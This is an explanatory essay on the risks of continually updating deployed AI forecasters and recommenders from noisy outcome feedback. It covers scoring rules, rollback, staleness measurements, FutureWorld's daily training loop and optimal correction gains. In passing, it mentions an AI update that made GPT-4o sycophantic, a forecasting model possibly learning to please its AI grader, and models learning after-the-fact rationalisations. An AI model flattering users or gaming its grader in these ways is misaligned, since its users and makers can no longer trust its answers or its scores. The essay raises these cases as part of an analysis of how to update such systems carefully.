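# The Risks of Continually Updating Deployed AI Systems on Noisy Outcome Feedback

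## How a deployed system learns from outcomes

Continual updating means changing an AI system after its release based on how its predictions or actions turned out. Developers can apply it to a weather forecaster, a fraud detector, a coding assistant or a language model that estimates the probability of political events. The aim is to keep the system current as the world changes. But each outcome is partly luck, and an update can alter much more than the developers wanted to fix.

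Suppose a language model forecasts rain in Dallas. On Monday evening it searches the web and gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, but Tuesday stays dry. That evening a program looks up the weather record, enters a 0 for "no rain" and scores the forecast by the squared gap between 0.70 and 0. The score is 0.49, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A training procedure then changes the system so that it gives a lower probability in similar conditions. If the procedure closes a tenth of the gap, the system will give 63% the next time the same signs appear. The changed system makes the forecast for Wednesday, and Wednesday's outcome will change the system again. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) runs a daily loop that is almost the same, with questions that include the highest temperature in Dallas.

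The dry Tuesday doesn't show whether 70% was a bad forecast. If rain follows such signs seven times in ten, dry days are expected the other three times, and the update moved the system away from the right answer. If the right figure was 40%, the same update moved it closer.

An outcome is what is known to have happened in a case where the system made a prediction or acted. Outcome feedback is a score derived from outcomes, or from user reactions standing in for them, and used to change the system. An update is any such change. The frozen model is the version the makers first released, kept unchanged as the baseline that updated versions must outperform.

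Forecasting questions are convenient for learning from outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that once an event resolves, its outcome serves as the label, so no person has to grade the forecast. Market prices can be a quicker substitute, but they include traders' errors. Where no event resolves, developers use people's reactions instead. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues use programmers' reactions to a coding model to train a new version as often as every five hours.

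In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) score an agent (a model that carries out tasks over several steps) on each task before it learns from that task. If the agent learned from the task first, its score would partly measure its memory of the answer.

### Scoring a forecast

The 0.49 in the Dallas case is a Brier score, which is the squared difference (p − y)² between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If it had rained that Tuesday, the same 70% forecast would have scored 0.09. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

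Lower squared error is better, so training procedures that maximise a reward use the negative of the error. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewards a 14-billion-parameter language model with −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answers that contain no readable probability need a separate rule. A strict version gives them −1, the worst possible reward. A softer version gives them −0.25, the same reward as a forecast of 50%.

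Log loss, the other common score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains on this score, again as a reward. The two scores part company over confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event does not |
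|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Log loss has no upper limit, so a single outcome that the system considered almost impossible can dominate the feedback from a whole batch.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the event has probability q, the average score of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p = q. The second comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. With q = 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and one who always answers 60% averages 0.22. That difference of 0.01 is small compared with the variation in individual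 scores, which for the perfect forecaster are 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and measuring it takes many forecasts. Of 100 events given a 70% probability, about 70 should happen. If only 60 do, the system is overconfident at that level by ten percentage points. A forecaster can be calibrated without helping people make decisions. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, one who answers 30% every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score distinguishes this forecaster, who averages 0.21, from one who can tell wet days from dry ones and so scores closer to 0.

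### What an update can change, and how to undo it

The training procedure in the Dallas case "changed the system", which could mean any of three things.

A deployed system can learn from outcomes through changes to its weights, the numbers inside a neural network (often billions of them) that determine its output. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this to agents while people are using them. Makers who kept a copy of the earlier weights can restore it, but they lose every update made since. Removing one update while keeping the later ones is much harder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains that weights have no "tombstone", the marker a database uses to record that an entry has been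 deleted.

Training a model in reverse on the data behind a bad update can have different effects depending on the order in which the model learned its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The loss of accuracy on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. Forgetting was generally slowest when the unwanted data had come last, as the data from a recent update would. The result applies to methods that use only the data to be forgotten. Retraining from scratch without those data still works, but it requires a full training run.

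Makers can also plan ahead for removing updates. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives each correction to a model its own key. Deleting the key restored the original answer and left the other corrections working. Those corrections were to single facts, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a behavior that a model learned from thousands of outcomes.

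The second option leaves the weights alone and changes what the model reads before it answers, either its standing instructions or a store of notes from past cases. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps such notes for a forecasting model and revises them weekly. Once a question resolves, the model writes a second analysis using the evidence now available. The system compares this with the original analysis and amends its notes on which factors matter for that type of question and how to turn evidence into a probability. For forecasts of an app's place in the download charts, a useful note would be to look at recent changes in rank and avoid relying on general popularity.

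A written note is in principle easy to find and delete, but most agents' memory only accumulates or overwrites, so the earlier state is lost, according to Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026). *ChronoMem* proposes saving a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo effects outside the memory, such as an email the agent sent because of a bad note. Deleting a single note also leaves behind any summaries that drew on it, as Ding and colleagues describe. Only 27 of the works in their survey offer any rollback mechanism.

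OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which changing a model's instructions was faster than replacing the model. When the company wanted to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, it changed the instructions late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, and that took around 24 hours.

Researchers have not settled whether records of past attempts or weight updates work better. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments. Giving the model records of past attempts raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. But agents that relied on the records often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, a side effect that the weight updates partly corrected. Fallah and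 colleagues found the opposite ranking on an adversarial task, where weight updates carried over better to later cases and led to less forgetting.

The third and shallowest kind of update is a correction layer, which changes only the forecast the system outputs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% may get 60%, and corrects this with Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a slope a and adds an intercept b. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) chooses the a and b that minimise log loss on past forecasts whose outcomes are known. With a = 2 and b = 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 restores the original forecasts exactly.

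### Noise, world change and model drift

Suppose that the Dallas forecasts start to score badly. There are three quite different explanations, and they call for different responses.

The first is noise, meaning variation in outcomes that carries no information about how good the system is. A run of dry days after 70% forecasts of rain can be just noise. Training on noise can change a model's reasoning as well as its forecast probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model on a single realised outcome can teach it reasoning that rationalises the outcome, such as an explanation of why it was always going to stay dry.

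World change is a real change in the relation between a system's inputs and the outcomes that follow. It is one form of what the research literature calls concept drift, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines as a change over time in the joint probability P(X, y) of inputs X and outcomes y. That probability is the product of P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | X), how often the outcome follows a given input. World change here means a change in P(y | X). For example, Dallas may have fewer weather maps of the type that precedes rain in summer. This changes only P(X), so a forecaster who reads each map correctly can continue as before. But if maps of that type used to precede rain 70% of the time and now do so 50% of the time, P(y | X) has changed and the old forecasts are wrong.

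Model drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour that its updates cause and its makers did not intend. Under the earlier rule, which removes a tenth of the error each time, three dry days in a row lower the forecast from 70% to 63%, then 57%, then 51%, even though the true chance of rain is still 70%. At that chance, about one in 37 three-day runs will be completely dry.

Forecast scores can get worse because the world has changed or because the model has drifted. To help tell which has happened, developers can run the frozen model on the same questions. If its scores have also got worse, the world has probably changed. If its scores have held steady while the updated system's have fallen, the updates are the more likely cause.

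### How often, and how far

A "rapidly updated" system may change often or change a lot with each update, and these are separate choices. The size of an update is easiest to express as its gain, the fraction of the latest observed error that it corrects. In the Dallas case, the gain was 0.1.

Suppose the world has changed, and a system still forecasts 70% for events that now happen 50% of the time. One team updates the system daily with a gain of 0.02. Another waits a month, averages thirty outcomes and applies a single correction with a gain of 0.45. On average, both close about nine points of the twenty-point gap by the end of the month. A third team updates daily, like the first, but with a gain of 0.45. Its system closes the gap within days, but from then on the last three outcomes carry 83% of the weight in its forecast. Three outcomes are mostly noise, so its forecasts are much noisier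 than the first team's.

Real systems combine the two settings in different ways. Han and colleagues update every day, but with a learning rate (the multiplier on each step of training) of one millionth. *Position* (2026), a paper on modular memory for agents, proposes a memory that takes in new experience as it arrives and weights that change only rarely. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) makes a similar distinction for changes in the world, separating the magnitude of a drift from how often drifts occur. One abrupt change a year can move the world as far as small daily changes do, and there is no reason to expect one updating schedule to suit both.

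### The argument for frequent updating

Advocates of updating tend to state parts of the case. Fallah and colleagues begin from the claim that deployed agents "must adapt to distribution shift", that is, to world change. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which keeps an agent's weights frozen and learns from the feedback that its ordinary work produces, holds that "the feedback is enough to learn from". Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

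1. The world changes, so frozen models get worse. A forecaster that was accurate at release will lose accuracy if nobody touches it.
2. Outcomes reveal the change through the noise. There are enough of them, soon enough, to separate a real shift from a run of luck.
3. Outcomes are a fair measure of the system. Those that reach the training procedure are correct, are typical of the cases the system handles, and do not depend on the system's own forecasts or actions in a way that distorts the score.
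4. Scoring better on outcomes makes the system better overall, including in respects that the score leaves out.
5. Nobody hostile controls enough of the outcomes to steer the system.
6. The makers catch bad updates in time, before they do serious harm or become too hard to undo.

The conclusion is that developers should update deployed systems frequently on outcome feedback, and that the updated systems will do better than frozen versions.

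## What is lost when a system is not updated

The argument for frequent updating starts from the premise that the world changes, so frozen models get worse. Staleness is the accuracy they lose as a result. An obvious way to measure it is to score a fixed model on each new day's cases and plot its average loss against its age, but that loss can also rise because the cases get harder.

Suppose the signs that used to precede rain in Dallas 70% of the time now precede it 50% of the time. A forecaster that still answers 70% when it sees them has an average Brier score of 0.29, up from 0.21 before the change. Half of that increase occurs because a 50% chance is harder to predict than a 70% one, so even a forecaster that knew the new figure would average 0.25. The other 0.04 comes from being out of date, and it equals the square of the forecast's 0.20 error.

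A fairer measure compares an old model with a fresh one on the same cases. If L(a) is the average loss of a model last trained a days ago, its staleness is L(a) − L(0), with both models scored on the same day because difficulty can vary from day to day. When Han and colleagues gave six leading models new forecasting questions on four consecutive days, all six did much worse on the third. One more day of age could hardly explain the drop, which Han and colleagues attributed to an abrupt shift in the questions.

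### Clicks and recommendations

Companies that predict clicks have measured how models become less accurate with age for more than a decade. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) trained models on one day's data and tested them on the following six days. Accuracy fell as the models aged, and retraining daily instead of weekly cut the error by about 1%. This was a useful gain for a site with more than 750 million daily users, but changing the type of model helped more. A combination of decision trees and logistic regression (two standard kinds of model) beat either one alone by over 3%.

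Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, tested much shorter update intervals at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They trained a model on the first five days of a seven-day public dataset of ad clicks, then simulated its deployment over the last two. The model updated at intervals of about five hours, one hour or half an hour, scoring each new slice of data before training on it. They compared it with a batch-trained model that received no updates over the same two days. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

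| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Even the slowest update schedule delivered about two thirds of the benefit of the fastest. The column of updated scores is a fairly clean test of update frequency, since the data and the kind of model stay the same and only the interval changes.

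By a rough estimate, updating instantly instead of every half hour would raise AUC by only about 0.015 points. The estimate assumes that accuracy falls steadily after each update. A model replaced every T hours is T/2 hours old on average, so going from five hours to one cuts the average age by two hours. That change raised AUC by 0.12 points, or 0.06 per hour. Going from one hour to half an hour cuts the average age by 15 minutes, as would going from half an hour to instant updates. At the same rate, each step should add 0.015 points, and the first added 0.02. The decline can't stay that steep for long, though. The model without updates was 24 hours old on average and would have lost about 1.4 points at that rate, but it lost about 0.4.

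A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models produced far larger AUC improvements, of 14% to 18% on each of seven days. These figures are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't say how old the batch-trained comparison model was. A 16% improvement on the simulation's AUC of 79.4 would give 92, so either the live comparison started from a much weaker model or the percentages measure something else.

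Different parts of a recommender go stale at different speeds. The system stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, and a shared neural network combines them into a prediction. Monolith sends changed embeddings to the live system about once a minute but updates the shared network only once a day, and Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the delay. They also found that backing up the training servers once a day was enough, even though a server that fails can then lose up to a day's learning. They say recommenders need fast updates because a user's interests can shift within a minute, while visual and linguistic patterns "barely develop in a time scale of centuries". If that is right, much of what a language model has in its weights goes stale slowly, though its knowledge of recent news clearly goes stale faster.

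In a more recent study at ByteDance, *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replayed a terabyte-scale record of the company's traffic. They also found that accuracy dropped quickly while the model went without updates, and that it recovered sharply after each one. Updating faster is difficult partly because copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model across a network takes over 26 minutes. Their system, LiveUpdate, avoids the copying by training small corrections on the machines that serve users. It was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than methods that send only the changed parameters. These differences are small, but Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which a 0.1% drop in accuracy can mean millions in lost revenue.

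### A code editor that learns from its users

Cursor's Tab model suggests code while a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Cursor trains the model using users' acceptance or rejection of its suggestions as the reward. The model receives over 400 million requests a day, which lets Cursor update it very often. RLinf, which builds software for reinforcement learning, calls Tab the first successful case of improving a live product this way, but gives no measurement of the improvement.

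A developer who depends on live users for feedback would want to release often even if programming never changed. Reinforcement learning of this kind is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from feedback on answers it has just produced. Once the weights have changed enough, users' reactions to the old version's suggestions are a poor guide to the new version's mistakes.

Such feedback can also come from prepared tasks instead of live users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes on-policy reinforcement learning on a mixture of these tasks. At each step, the model attempts 64 of them, eight times each, and learns from the attempts. Because the model generates new answers at each step, the developers can use tasks of any age.

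RLinf built a small imitation of Cursor's loop. Its code-editor plug-in records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so it had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rate each suggestion from 0 to 10. After training on these ratings, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test examples, passing a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5. This is decent evidence that training on feedback works, but it isn't evidence about staleness, because the examples came from a fixed collection. DeepSeek-V3.1 also scored the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3.1 rates highly.

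### FutureWorld and its daily models

FutureWorld, the daily loop that Han and colleagues built, comes closest to testing frequent updates on real-world events. It gathers about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites. A language model filters out questions that are unsafe, trivial or impossible to settle, and the system keeps 500 spread across subjects. All of them should be settled the next day. At 20:00 the model in training makes four separate forecasts for each question, running at least one web search per forecast. The system stores every forecast along with the searches and reasoning behind it. The following evening it looks up what happened, gives each forecast a reward based on its Brier score and updates the model's weights.

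The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each forecast against the other three on the same question. If it rains, a forecast of 80% beats one of 60%, and training makes the reasoning behind the 80% forecast more likely. Comparing forecasts within a question removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, but not the effect of luck, since a dry day would have favoured the 60% forecast.

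Many outcomes arrive late. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no outcome at the scheduled time, for reasons such as a website publishing late or an event being cancelled. Waiting one more evening reduced this to 20%. To keep to a daily schedule, Han and colleagues discard questions that have no outcome on time. This leaves about 320 questions a day and may skew the training if late outcomes differ from prompt ones.

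Han and colleagues trained three open models with roughly 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters for eight days and saved a copy of each model every day. All the copies then forecast the same 500 new questions on the same evening, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while Brier scores and calibration error fell. The day-eight copies did better than the original models in most subject areas.

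This improvement may not be due to daily updating itself. The day-eight copy has had eight times as much training as the day-one copy, as well as more recent training, and the quantity alone could account for the improvement. One of Han and colleagues' experiments gives some support to this explanation. They trained the smallest model on different numbers of questions per day over the same four-day schedule, and more questions generally gave better forecasts.

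Some of the improvement may come from learning something even more basic, such as how to format answers. On a separate benchmark, the smallest model scored zero before training because it hardly ever gave its answers in the required format. Eight days is also a short time for a model's knowledge to become outdated, especially if it reads the news before each forecast.

### Training once on old outcomes

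A single round of training on questions that have already resolved can also improve a forecaster a lot, as we would expect if quantity is what matters. *Future-as-Label* trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, giving it only news published before each date. On 293 later questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. Its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model about seven times larger, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The trained model was not updated after training ended, and the paper lists feedback loops during deployment among the things it did not evaluate.

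*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used a larger dataset of 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, according to Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) in *Do Your Own Research*. Its 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, with half the calibration error.

Afifi and colleagues trained a model in one pass over 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, although the questions were hard ones that traders had not effectively settled.

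Giving the models the market price improved their Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, which Afifi and colleagues describe as several times the size of any training effect they measured. For a forecaster that can look things up, current information when it makes a forecast may be worth much more than current weights.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, tried to learn more from each outcome. Their model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, and they scored each forecast against the outcome, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training tasks. The Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (Many of these questions have several possible answers, and the score sums the squared errors over all of them, so it runs higher than for yes-or-no questions.) Using several dates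 per event worked better than using one. The training dates ended in February 2026 and the test ran from March to May, so the benefit outlasted the training by at least weeks. A breakdown by month would show whether it was fading.

Ye and colleagues also analysed a flaw that more outcomes will not fix. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of forecasts, and that spread depends on what happened. Suppose a large group of forecasts clusters around 70% for an event whose true probability is 70%. If the event happens, the penalty for a forecast p is (1 − p)², which varies little across the group. If it doesn't, the penalty is p², which varies more than twice as much. Dividing by the spread therefore weakens the training signal more when the event doesn't happen. Under Ye and colleagues' formula, the update's target is then about 84% instead of 70%, and once the forecasts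 reach 84%, the target becomes 93%. A team that updated daily this way would become overconfident sooner. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread avoids the problem, and *Future-as-Label* does this.

### One batch or many updates

None of these forecasting studies compares many small updates with one large update on the same data. That comparison would take three copies of a model: one kept frozen, one trained on each outcome as it arrives, and one trained on all of those outcomes in a single batch at the end of the period. All three would then forecast the same new questions. The batch-trained copy's lead over the frozen copy would measure the value of training on outcomes, and the frequently updated copy's lead over the batch-trained copy would measure the value of updating frequently. FutureWorld has no batch-trained copy, while *Future-as-Label* and Ye and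 colleagues have no frequently updated copy.

Frequent updates could be useful even if the daily-updated and batch-trained copies end up forecasting equally well. Suppose the frozen model scores 0.25, where lower is better, and both trained copies score 0.21 after eight days. If the daily copy improved evenly, its forecasts would be about 0.02 better on average over those eight days than those available to users still waiting for the batch-trained copy. After that, the two copies are equal. The advantage recurs only if the world keeps changing fast enough to make the training out of date.

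Researchers could run this experiment without waiting for live events by replaying a year of resolved questions with daily, monthly and no updates. This would give forecasting the kind of staleness curve that advertising has had since 2014. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, already tests changes to its system by replaying resolved questions, using research tools that return no documents dated after the simulated present. It compares each changed system with the existing one question by question, so the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out. It reports that systems rank similarly on replayed and live questions.

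### Why clicks are a favourable case

For now, the good evidence that updating more often itself helps comes from click prediction. Click prediction and code completion have many outcomes, short delays before those outcomes are known, and errors that do little harm. Most other uses of AI lack at least one of these features.

Yu and colleagues mention a Pinterest system that takes in 30 million requests every five minutes, while FutureWorld gets about 320 usable outcomes a day. With 320 outcomes, a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 70% chance will still have a daily average Brier score that varies by about 0.01 through luck alone. Answering 60% instead would worsen the expected score by the same amount. With 400 million outcomes, about the number of requests Cursor Tab gets in a day, the variation from luck would be negligible.

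Speed matters because an outcome reflects the world as it was when the outcome occurred, and measures the accuracy of the model version that made the prediction. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds. Shoppers can take longer, and Liu and colleagues had to build storage for cases in which someone buys an item days after seeing it. Political questions may take months to resolve, and by then a system updated daily would be dozens of versions ahead.

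When a video recommender chooses badly, the viewer loses a few seconds, and the clicks that follow help to correct the model, so some bad updates are tolerable on the way to good ones. Hospital risk models also become outdated, but they have far fewer outcomes to learn from, those outcomes often take months to arrive, and a bad update can harm a patient.

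## How large a correction a noisy outcome justifies

The argument for frequent updating also depends on outcomes revealing changes in the world despite the noise. A single outcome reveals very little. Suppose a system forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and the true chance is equally likely to be 70% or 65%. The chance of a dry day is 30% if the forecast is right and 35% if it is too high. One dry day therefore raises the probability that the forecast is too high only from 50% to about 54%.

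To find a five-point error reliably, developers need hundreds of resolved cases. Among n independent events that each have probability p, the share that happens has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7 this is 46 percentage points for one event and 4.6 for a hundred. A test at the 5% significance level reports an error when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the forecast. For the test to catch a real error of size δ 80% of the time (its "power"), δ has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p)/n), which rearranges to

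n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 660. Because δ is squared, detecting a 20-point error takes only about 41 cases, while detecting a one-point error takes about 16,500. The figure of 41 is rough because the formula uses a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred data points.

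All 660 cases must also have forecasts near 70%. If a tenth of FutureWorld's daily outcomes qualify, collecting 660 takes three weeks. Comparing two versions of a system takes longer because both scores are noisy. To tell 70% accuracy from 65% on separate sets of questions, each version needs about 1,370 questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation and can account for questions that are hard for both models.

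When outcomes are rare, collecting enough of them to judge a forecaster can take decades. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to be 95% sure of building a better record than someone tossing a coin.

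Developers can make a small correction after each batch of outcomes, without waiting for a statistically significant result, and let the corrections accumulate. But if the corrections are too large, the system can end up worse than it would have been with none.

### The funnel experiment

W. Edwards Deming, who taught statistical quality control to manufacturers, demonstrated this with a marble and a funnel. Someone drops the marble through the funnel at a target, and it bounces and rolls to a stop some distance away. The natural response is to move the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction before the next drop. Deming called such adjustments "tampering", according to the Deming Institute. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) reports that he credited the demonstration to Lloyd Nelson.

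Let f be the funnel's position relative to the target, ε the random scatter of a drop, with variance σ², and z = f + ε the place where the marble lands. Then:

- Moving the funnel by the full error puts it at f − z = −ε, so its new position is just the last drop's scatter with the sign reversed.
- The next marble lands at ε′ − ε, where ε′ is the new scatter, and the variance of that difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ².

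Leaving the funnel alone over the target gives a variance of σ², so full correction doubles it.

The same happens to rain forecasts. If the true chance of rain is always 70% and the system corrects its full error every day, it forecasts 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. It is wrong 42% of the time, and its average Brier score is 0.42, twice the 0.21 of a constant 70% forecast. Partial corrections do less damage. With a gain of K, the variance settles at 2/(2 − K) times its original level, so the gain of 0.1 in the Dallas case raises the average score from 0.21 to 0.22, about the same as a constant 60% forecast would score.

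Olsen describes two other rules that are worse because their errors keep growing. One puts the funnel on the opposite side of the target from the last marble, at the same distance. The other puts it directly over where the last marble landed, like a worker who matches each piece to the previous one and never checks the original. A model trained only to imitate its previous version, with a small random error each time, would drift in the same way.

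Every adjustment hurts in Deming's experiment, though, because the process is stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that stable processes are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. If something keeps moving the funnel off target, not adjusting it is also a mistake.

### The best gain when the world is moving

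The simplest model with both noise and world change is the random walk plus noise. Here it describes a system's bias, the gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities. Each day, the world changes the bias by a random step with variance W, and the day's outcomes give a measurement of the bias with noise of variance V. The choice of gain depends only on the ratio q = W/V.

Suppose the system makes fifty forecasts near 70% every day and learns the outcomes that evening. The noise in the day's average error has a standard deviation of √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 points, so V is about 42 in squared points. If the true bias wanders by 0.5 points a day, W is 0.25 and q is about 0.006.

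To find the best constant gain, let P be the variance of the bias just before the day's outcomes arrive.

1. A correction with gain K removes a fraction K of the bias but also adds K times the noise. The variance left is (1 − K)²P + K²V.
2. This is smallest when K = P/(P + V), and substituting that value gives a remaining variance of KV.
3. Overnight the world takes another step, so in the long run P = KV + W.
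4. Putting this P into the formula for K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and the positive solution is K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

Shephard (2013) gives the same gain in a slightly different form in *Martingale unobserved component models* and calls the result well known. In the example, K is about 0.07, so the steady error variance KV is about 3.1 and the typical error after each update is 1.8 points.

Other gains can be compared with a frozen model that starts perfectly calibrated. Its typical error after t days is 0.5 × √t points.

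| Daily gain | Typical error, in points | Days until the frozen model is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 0.07 (best) | 1.8 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 3.8 | 56 |
| 1.00 | 6.5 | 168 |

For the first five and a half months, a team that corrects the full error every day does worse than a team that leaves its model frozen. Averaged over a whole year, it does only slightly better. With the best gain (the fraction of the error corrected each day), the updated model overtakes the frozen one in under two weeks, and any gain from 0.05 to 0.10 works almost equally well.

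Collecting more outcomes reduces the error slowly. When q is small, the best achievable error is roughly the fourth root of WV, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many outcomes. Going from fifty outcomes a day to 800 reduces the typical error from 1.8 points to 0.8. With one outcome a day, as in the Dallas case, the best gain is only 0.01 and the error is 4.8 points. The gain of 0.1 used in that case would leave an error of more than 10 points if the bias wandered by 0.5 points a day.

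### Small steps and large batches

A daily gain of 0.07 makes each correction small, but the corrections add up. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves that updating with a fixed gain K at intervals of Δt is equivalent to averaging past observations with exponentially declining weights. An observation's weight falls to 37% after a time constant of −Δt/ln(1 − K), which is 13 days in the example. Shephard instead measures the time the weight takes to fall to a tenth, which is 30 days here. So most of the evidence behind today's correction comes from about 1,500 outcomes over the past month.

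A team that updates once a month can give the same outcomes the same weights as a team that updates daily, by saving thirty days of results, weighting recent days more heavily and making one correction with a gain of 0.90. On the day of the update, its system is exactly as accurate as one updated daily. Its accuracy then declines until the next update, so its typical error over the month is 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for daily updates. With weekly updates and a gain of 0.42, the typical error is 2.0 points. Moving from monthly to weekly updates therefore brings most of the benefit of updating more often, as five-hourly updates did in ByteDance's click data. Moving to daily updates while still correcting 90% of the latest error would raise the typical error to 5.9 points.

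A correction layer lets developers set the gain directly. With weight updates they have to measure it, because they can't tell from the learning rate how far the forecasts will move. They can ask the model the same questions before and after an update and calculate what fraction of the observed error it removed. That fraction may differ between subjects, so a single update can correct too little on sport and far too much on elections.

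### Four gains on real temperature forecasts

The US National Weather Service corrects some of its forecasts with this kind of rule. In *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, Glahn tried gains of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 on daily forecasts up to 11 days ahead for 1,319 weather stations. In the cool season, all four gains reduced the average bias of the temperature forecasts, and 0.1 reduced it most.

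The two smaller gains, however, consistently reduced the average size of the errors, while in the cool season the two larger ones made temperature forecasts for more than six days ahead less accurate than if Glahn had not corrected them. The bias and accuracy results are consistent because the noise in a volatile correction averages out over a season but still adds error to each day's forecast. A team that judged its updates by long-run bias alone would have chosen the worst of the four gains.

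Glahn recommends a gain between 0.025 and 0.05 and says the exact value within that range matters little, which is consistent with the table above. If the random-walk model fits these forecasts, such gains are best when a day's noise is 20 to 40 times as large as a day's real change in bias. Glahn also capped the error that any one observation could contribute, at 20°F for day-ahead forecasts, so that a broken thermometer could not ruin the correction.

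### Sudden breaks and passing changes

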